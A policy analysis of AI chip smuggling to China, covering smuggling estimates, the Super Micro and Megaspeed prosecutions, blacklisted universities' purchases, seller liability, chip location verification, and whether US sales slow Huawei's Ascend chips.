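Supporters of licensed exports can reasonably argue that legal supply reduces smugglers' profit margins. Demand on the Chinese grey market appeared to weaken after the US government let H20 sales resume in July 2025, although Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered once Beijing restricted purchases. By then, however, the *Financial Times* had found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on that market. Licensing H200 sales does much less to reduce demand for smuggled B200s than for smuggled H200s.

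### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, based on multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure as the starting point for his 2025 estimate. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

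| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, chips | As CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | As CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
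| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher in H100-equivalents mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all AI compute in China at its median estimate, and most of it at the top of its range.

Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating the number of smuggled chips from both supply and demand. On the supply side, it added up chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the demand side, it assumed that between 20 and 200 dealers were active in China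 in 2025 and that most handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000.

The overlap between the two results is only weak confirmation of either, because the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging the two sets of simulations narrowed the final range and raised the median. Servers made by Super Micro and chips missing from Megaspeed account for 89% of the supply-side count. Epoch AI treated these as separate, but a December 2026 indictment alleges that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers, so some chips may have been counted twice.

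Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods that pass through Malaysia. Some of the servers also may not have contained restricted chips.

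C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but this is a minimum because C4ADS counted just the chips that the trade records named explicitly.

None of the three estimates covers 2026. In April, Epoch AI said the break-up of several large smuggling operations might have reduced the flow, but it made no forecast.

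### The main prosecutions

The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The table covers the better-documented cases, with chip counts from Epoch AI and values from prosecutors.

| Case | Chips | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro servers | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion | Indictment; chip count estimated from the value |
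| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 | About $3.9 million | Charges |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Not stated | Millions of dollars | Charges |

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* named Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, and Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia that could not have stored or used so many. According to the indictment, $510 million of the servers went on to China in April and May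 2025, and brokers working with the defendants diverted most of all the servers sold to China.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its checks.

Not every prosecution involves chips that reached China. In the Zheng case, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three defendants of trying to buy chips from a Californian company for shipment through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

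Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so its prosecutors charged people with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Fortune (2025) put the sales involved at about $390 million. Epoch AI's list includes two Singapore cases with the same combined value and about 15,600 chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia within about two years. It installed the hardware in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere and rented it out. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. Published figures for Megaspeed's business differ, partly because they measure different things.

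| Source | What it counts | Value | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI | Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2023 to November 2025 | At least $4.6 billion | At least 136,000 |
| C4ADS, citing press reports | Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion | Not stated |
| Evertiq, citing earlier reports | Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases over two years | More than $4.8 billion | Not stated |
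| The Information | Imports by a wider network of companies over three years | More than $7.5 billion | 240,000 reportedly moved to China |

The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, which relays The Information's findings about companies connected to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang. If the 240,000 figure is right, this network accounted for about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The article says the chips were mostly H100s and H200s, while Epoch AI thinks most of Megaspeed's missing chips were Blackwells, so the two accounts may describe different shipments.

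The suspicion of diversion began with an inventory gap. According to Bloomberg, Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI values the difference at about $1.7 billion, but its model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China. Some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) described a US visit to a Malaysian technology park where Nvidia products ordered by Megaspeed were still in their boxes.

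The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, in 2024. Super Micro says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Federal agents inspected Megaspeed in June and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

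Singapore's police opened an inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations by Megaspeed and other companies. A year later, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They warned her and barred her from returning to the country. These are the only official conclusions so far about anyone who ran the company.

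On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to the Super Micro indictment. Shao owns and runs a Chinese electronics company that, according to the indictment, has links to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the company makes components for missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China.

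AsiaOne's *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Shao tried to buy the servers through various companies but acknowledged in text messages that Megaspeed was the real purchaser. Some of the servers allegedly went to a customer the indictment calls "Conglomerate-1", which appears to be Alibaba. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers in Shao's case at more than 1,000. Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three conspiracy charges, for violating export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States. Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the evidence.

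Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. In November the company said that it conducted "legitimate and lawful business" and that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. That inventory could resolve much of the dispute over the 50,000 missing chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. But he also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The company says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations. Nothing made public so far proves that Nvidia knew of any diversion when it supplied Megaspeed.

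Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, was also a plausible customer. Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia at the time, which could explain both its large orders and its big Chinese tenant. The alleged crime was moving the machines to China, which a seller would not learn from an order form.

### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Chinese procurement records provide evidence from buyers. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a little-known local company as its supplier of two H200s, for a total of 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 each. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (EconoTimes,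 2026) notes that the record does not confirm delivery or show where the chips came from. Nvidia had begun licensed H200 shipments in August, so the chips could have been resold from a licensed order, which would also break US rules.

The university's earlier rental contracts may be stronger evidence of diversion. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. No licensed H200 had reached China by then, so the servers were either diverted or outside the country. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of a single H200 in the October purchase, so renting seems much cheaper for a university that needs only a few months of computing.

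Other universities have made similar purchases. Shenzhen University bought three H100s for 769,800 yuan in September 2026, and Wuhan University of Technology bought a server with one H100 for 355,000 yuan in June. According to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, including two with known military ties that had bought them in recent months. In March, Baptista reported that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips, but could not establish their source.

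Chinese universities and research institutes have bought restricted chips in small quantities. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counted 56, worth $1.7 million, in their contracts between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, where a regulator could easily miss them. One state-owned telecoms institute bought four Nvidia A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

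Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined a wider sample of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found a network of 374 companies that supplied the Chinese armed forces, defence universities and state enterprises. Costello concluded that the controls had caused shortages and friction but had not stopped military buyers from getting American chips.

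Procurement records show that buyers the US government has blacklisted by name can openly order restricted chips from Chinese dealers, in quantities useful for military research. The records cannot show how much compute China has obtained, because a company building a large cluster has no reason to publish a tender. An A100 listed in a tender may also have entered China legally before October 2022.

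### What a seller must know about its customer

US law forbids a seller to go ahead with a transaction if it knows that an export-control violation has occurred or is about to occur, but it does not require a chip maker to guarantee where every chip ends up. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the rule on rented chips. BIS's guidance lets a seller rely on what its customer says unless there are "red flags", such as a buyer with no history in the business or an order that does not fit the buyer's facilities. If there are red flags, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.

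C4ADS reads the rules as requiring exporters to trace the users of their products down the supply chain, though it says enforcement is patchy. But a chip designer often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a data-centre company. Each seller may know its own customer but little about the buyers further down the chain.

The Wire China found public records showing that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, so they do not prove any violations. But they suggest that a determined compliance team could learn a good deal about some partners from public information.

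A company that earns money on each chip has a reason not to look too hard. Checking a buyer costs money, and if the check reveals a likely diversion, the seller has to give up the sale. Let *q* be the chance that the buyer intends to divert the chips, *k* the cost of a check that would reveal this, *m* the seller's margin and *L* the penalty, which the seller pays with probability *p* if it ships the chips and the buyer diverts them. Leaving conscience and reputation aside, the check is worthwhile only when:

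p × L > m + k / q

Suppose a seller would earn a $20 million margin on a $30 million order of 1,000 chips. If checking the buyer costs $200,000 and there is a 5% chance that the buyer is a smuggler, the check makes financial sense only if the expected penalty for a diverted order exceeds $24 million. The maximum civil fine on this sale is $60 million, so the seller would need to face at least a 40% chance of paying it. If prosecutors must also prove that the seller knew about the diversion, the real chance may be far below 40%.

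The lost margin accounts for $20 million of the $24 million, so making checks cheaper would barely change the result. But while chips are scarce, a seller that refuses a suspicious order can sell the chips to someone else, so it loses much less than $20 million. Nvidia therefore has a stronger financial reason to check its customers during a shortage than it would have in a slump.

Inspections carried out for other purposes do not prevent diversion. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia staff, but they came to make sure that the equipment was properly installed, and servers can still be moved after such a visit.

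### Liability, penalties and inspectors

Congress could make the manufacturer pay for diverted chips whether or not it knew about the diversion. A penalty of $30,000 for each of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were diverted in 2025 would have totalled $8.4 billion, or about 4% of the revenue Nvidia reported for roughly the same year. Nvidia would pay less than this because officials would detect only some of the chips, but it would still have a strong reason to find out where its products go.

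The companies could object that strict liability punishes them for other people's fraud. Super Micro already describes itself as a victim of its former staff. Strict liability would also encourage sellers to drop small or new customers in places such as Malaysia, including honest ones, and some of those customers might turn to Huawei. A lower charge for companies that can document careful checks would partly answer the objection, but it would lead to more disputes over what counts as careful.

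Larger fines would help deter companies with assets to lose. If the maximum fine were four times the value of the transaction, a 12.5–25% chance of being fined would be enough to deter an intermediary, down from 25–50%. But a shell company with $2 million in the bank cannot pay a $120 million fine. For the people behind it, the chance of arrest matters more than the length of the sentence, which can already be up to 20 years.

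More inspectors would raise the odds of detection for everyone. CNAS (2025) reported that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its responsibilities grew after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip controls. A $1 million team of inspectors that prevented the diversion of 100 chips a year would cost $10,000 per chip, at most a third of the chip's price. But American inspectors need the host country's consent, and they see only what is in the building on the day they visit. The June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed came after the company had bought billions of dollars of equipment.

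### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips that can prove roughly where they are could be checked between inspections. In the most demanding design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message to which only that chip can produce the correct reply, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so each millisecond of delay means at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

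The test is better at confirming that a chip is where its operator says it is than at proving that it has been diverted. A slow answer may mean only that the network is busy, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer. But an operator that claims to have 50,000 chips in Malaysia and cannot get most of them to answer would need to explain why. The test also does not show who is using the chips, so it would not detect a prohibited rental.

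The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to have a way to verify the chips' location. As drafted, it allows for facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is much weaker than a signal from the chip because it relies on the word of a company that earns money from the sale. A signal gives the seller location information, so the seller cannot later claim not to have had it.

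In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with him by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account.

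Nvidia has publicly objected on grounds of security and trust. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building back doors or "kill switches" into chips, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them and customers would lose confidence in American technology. The worry about customers' confidence has some basis, since Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over suspected back doors in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking. But a location check does not need to disable a chip or read a customer's data, so most of Reber's argument applies to a stronger measure than the one in the bill. Engineers would still have to protect the checking system, and foreign customers might dislike having to report to an American company.

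The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days of 9 December. A requirement for new chips would do little about the hundreds of thousands that may already be in China, unless Nvidia could add the check to older models through a software update and their owners chose to install it.

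## Do American sales hold back China's own chip makers?

Chinese companies that bought, rented or smuggled Nvidia chips usually had a Chinese alternative, most often Huawei's Ascend series. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that every Ascend chip a US ban forces a Chinese company to buy makes a future rival stronger. David Sacks made the same argument from the White House in 2025. If they are right, licences such as those for almost 880,000 H200s and similar chips serve American security as well as Nvidia's profits.

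### The case for selling

Selling AI chips gives Huawei money for its next design. The company expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Customers also find faults that Huawei's own engineers would miss. A larger volume spreads the cost of each design over more chips and gives the factories practice, which usually raises the share of chips that work. Huawei could then sell a cheaper and better product in other countries.

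When Nvidia wins the order instead, Huawei loses all of this and Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Sacks wanted to sell chips to China that were behind the best American ones but good enough to keep Huawei from having its home market to itself.

### How software lock-in works

Researchers usually write code in PyTorch, a free programming framework, rather than writing instructions for a chip directly. PyTorch passes each calculation to ready-made libraries. On an Nvidia machine, those libraries are part of CUDA, a software platform that runs only on Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

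A simple PyTorch program can move from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN with few changes. But a large developer also has code its engineers have tuned by hand for one kind of chip, to speed up the slowest calculations or to keep thousands of processors exchanging data. The engineers have to rewrite that code for Huawei's Ascend chips, then check that the model still learns properly, since small differences in rounding can spoil a long training run. They also lose their debugging tools and years of fixes published by other people.

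Suppose a large developer that spends $500 million a year on chips switches from American chips to Huawei's. It assigns 200 engineers to the switch for a year, at $150,000 each, and its new machines do 20% less useful work for the first six months. That costs $30 million in salaries and about $50 million in lost computing. The total of $80 million is 4% of what the company will spend on chips over four years, so a modest discount from Huawei would cover it. On the same assumptions, a start-up that spends $5 million a year on chips and needs ten engineers would pay about $2 million, or 10% of its four-year chip budget.

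A lasting difference in efficiency matters more to the large developer. If its programs run at 45% of an Nvidia chip's theoretical speed but only 30% of an Ascend chip's, Huawei has to charge a third less for the same theoretical performance.

A ban on American chips makes Chinese customers rewrite their code for Huawei's chips, whatever Huawei charges. Once they have done that, they no longer have the work of switching as a reason to stay with Nvidia, and going back would be expensive too. Each new user also makes CANN, Huawei's software, better for the next one. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which export controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the work exposes weaknesses, and Huawei fixes them. It considers this loop still "nascent", with CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

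### Beijing's support for Chinese chips

Critics of the sales reply that Beijing will support its chip makers whatever the United States does. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the US controls on AI chips. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. BIS wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades".

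Beijing can also decide how many Nvidia chips enter the country. Press reports describe a series of restrictions:

- August 2025: Officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg.
- September 2025: The internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for China, according to the *Financial Times*.
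- November 2025: Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.
- January 2026: The authorities told customs officers that H200s could not enter, then approved a first batch for a few large companies, according to Reuters.

In October 2026, Chinese companies still needed approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls*, 2026).

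Beijing's control over imports is a serious problem for Huang's argument, because it can reserve for Huawei every order Huawei can fill and let in Nvidia chips for the rest. American sales then add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. In December 2025, days after Trump approved H200 sales, Sacks acknowledged part of this problem when he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

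### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Huang telling the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls. The later figures come from the research firm IDC, which counts AI chips for data centres.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share | Nvidia chips shipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2022 | About 95% (Huang) | – | – |
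| 2024 | About 70% | About 23% | 1.9 million |
| 2025 | About 55% | About 20% | 2.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | 678,000 |

Nvidia holds 34% of China's AI-chip market and Huawei 28%, according to the latest figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The figures imply a market of about two million chips in six months, of which Huawei supplied roughly 560,000. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that specialised AI processors, a category that Chinese makers dominate, sold 1.016 million units, more than the more general graphics processors that Nvidia makes.

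Huang has also said that Nvidia's position in China had "dropped to zero", which is closer to the truth for its advanced chips than for its chips overall. IDC counts every unit equally, whether it is a modest server card or an H200. Nvidia's accounts show very few sales of Hopper chips to China in the first half of 2026, so most of the 678,000 units were probably weaker models or stock that distributors already held.

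Nvidia shipped more chips to China in 2025 than in 2024, but its share of the growing market fell because Chinese makers took most of the growth. In the first half of 2026, its shipments were 44% lower than a year earlier, despite the new US licences. Huang can reply that the controls provoked Beijing's restrictions. The earlier investment fund suggests that China would have built up Huawei anyway, though perhaps less urgently.

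### What Chinese developers train on

Market shares do not show which chips developers use for their hardest work. The table relies on the developers' own papers and announcements, except for the R2 entry, which relies on Epoch AI's description.

| Model | Year | Training chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | Nvidia H800 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 2025 | Nvidia H800 |
| DeepSeek R2, planned | 2025 | Huawei Ascend, then Nvidia |
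| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend chips |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image | 2026 | Huawei Ascend |

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best public evidence of lock-in to Nvidia. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. In February 2026, Reuters quoted a US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China.

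Pangu and GLM-Image show that models can be trained on Ascend chips. Both developers were on the US Entity List when they announced the models, so they could not lawfully buy Nvidia's chips. This supports Huang's point that denying companies American chips pushes them towards Huawei. But it suggests that developers with a choice still prefer Nvidia after four years of controls, as Epoch AI also observes.

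### How much Huawei can make

The lock-in argument will matter soon only if Huawei can fill the orders that Nvidia loses. Epoch AI has estimated both companies' output in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
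| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | Less than 4% |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |

Huawei's whole output for 2026 is therefore about equal to the H200s and similar chips that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. But if the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does only about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects hundreds or thousands of chips into one system, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip when the software can keep most communication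 between neighbouring chips.

Other Chinese companies add to the total. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects Huawei and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon aimed to make that many chips in 2026, but it needs much of the same factory capacity and memory as Huawei.

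### Yield and memory

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's new dies. US and Dutch controls keep it from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each wafer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its packaging partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

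Defects hurt large dies most. If they fall at random with an average density of *d* per square centimetre, the share of good dies of area *A* is roughly:

yield = e^(−d × A)

Huawei's 910C, its best chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, but at an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. A standard wafer has room for about 80 large dies or 143 small ones, so it would produce 21 working large dies or 64 working small ones, enough for 10 older chips or 32 newer ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the die.

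Even with a yield of 45%, SMIC has enough capacity to make the dies for Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which it called a conservative estimate. If a third of that went to the Ascend 950, SMIC could make the dies for about 7.7 million chips a year, five times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output.

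Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks from foreign suppliers before BIS restricted the memory in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, which limits them mainly to processing users' questions rather than generating answers. The rest would use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

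China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will also do far more computation per gigabyte of memory. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make chips with the combined computing power of 12 million to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

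These forecasts come from one organisation, Epoch AI, and Chinese companies could do better than it expects. Reports of a Chinese advance in DUV lithography in July 2026, and a later announcement of new technology by CXMT, both caused sharp falls in the shares of foreign tool makers, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). But the forecast gap for 2026 is so large that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if the forecasts had a sizeable error. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, it would still make only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

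### What lost orders cost a company that is sold out

A company that already sells everything it can make loses no sales when a competitor enters, unless the competitor fills the whole shortage. Let *D* be the computing power that Chinese buyers want at current prices, *S* the amount that Chinese chip makers can supply and *X* the amount that American companies sell. If buyers choose American chips first, the sales that Chinese makers lose are:

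S + X − D, or zero if that is negative

All figures are in H100-equivalents. Here *S* is 1.1 million, which is Epoch AI's figure for Huawei plus a rough allowance for other Chinese makers. *X* is 880,000, the minimum computing power of the American chips that BIS had approved. The demand levels are assumptions.

| Demand | Shortage before American sales | Chinese sales lost | Computing power added in China |
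| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 million | 1.9 million | 0 | 880,000 |
| 2.0 million | 900,000 | 0 | 880,000 |
| 1.5 million | 400,000 | 480,000 | 400,000 |
| 1.1 million | 0 | 880,000 | 0 |

Chinese demand probably exceeds two million chips. Applications from Nvidia and AMD covered 3.4 million, though the companies may have asked for more than they needed. Buyers also pay smugglers a premium, which would make little sense if good Chinese chips were plentiful. So American sales would mostly add to China's computing power, and Huawei would still sell the chips it made.

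But competition could force Huawei to lower its prices. A 10% cut would cost it $1.2 billion of its expected AI chip revenue, equal to about 5% of the roughly $25 billion the whole company spent on research in 2024. That loss probably wouldn't stop work on the next Ascend chip, especially with state support.

American chip sales can slow the adoption of Huawei's software, CANN, even if Huawei has no surplus chips to sell. A laboratory that gets 50,000 H200s can put off moving its training code to CANN, and Huawei loses that laboratory's advice. Huang's argument is most convincing on this point. It would be stronger towards 2030 if Chinese memory becomes plentiful and Huawei starts to look for customers. The United States has to weigh this benefit against the computing power that China gains immediately.

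The shortage also means that US controls have opposite effects on Huawei. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, while the restrictions on memory, factories and tools keep it from supplying them. Those restrictions affect other companies that also want to sell to China.

### The tool makers' business in China

Five companies supply most of the machines that make advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Their annual reports show the share of each company's sales that comes from China. ASML's figures cover new and used machines but not service.

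| Company | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASML | 41% | 33% |
| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 43% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | About 42% |

Tokyo Electron's figures are for its financial years ending in March 2024 and March 2025. In October 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party calculated that the five equipment makers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, or 39% of their combined sales. That was 66% more than in 2022, when the controls began, as Chinese factories bought heavily while they still could.

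China's share of ASML's sales has fallen, and in January 2026 the company told investors to expect about 20% that year. AI has lifted ASML's sales everywhere, so 20% of the €44 billion to €45 billion it now forecasts for 2026 would still be about €9 billion. According to Huxiu, customers are discussing orders as far ahead as 2030, and ASML's management does not expect to meet demand in 2027 and 2028. A refused Chinese order would therefore cost ASML less than in 2024, because another buyer could take the machine.

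Selling China a chipmaking tool can help its chip makers more than selling it a chip. On the assumptions used above, a factory with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month could make the dies for 3.9 million Ascend 950s a year, together matching the computing power of almost two million H100s, if Huawei had the memory. Many tools last well over a decade. But most Chinese buyers make ordinary chips for cars, appliances and phones. A DUV machine can make those chips or AI chips, so the seller has to judge what the buyer will do with it.

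Tool makers have their own version of the lock-in argument. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that Chinese lithography companies have made little notable progress and lack incentive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). A complete ban might give them that incentive if they lack it because Chinese factories can still buy ASML's older machines. ASML earns money from those sales, but Fouquet's argument is better founded than Huang's in one respect, because no Chinese machine yet matches ASML's, whereas Huawei already has a chip that the Chinese government can require people to use.

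### Controls on tools since December 2024

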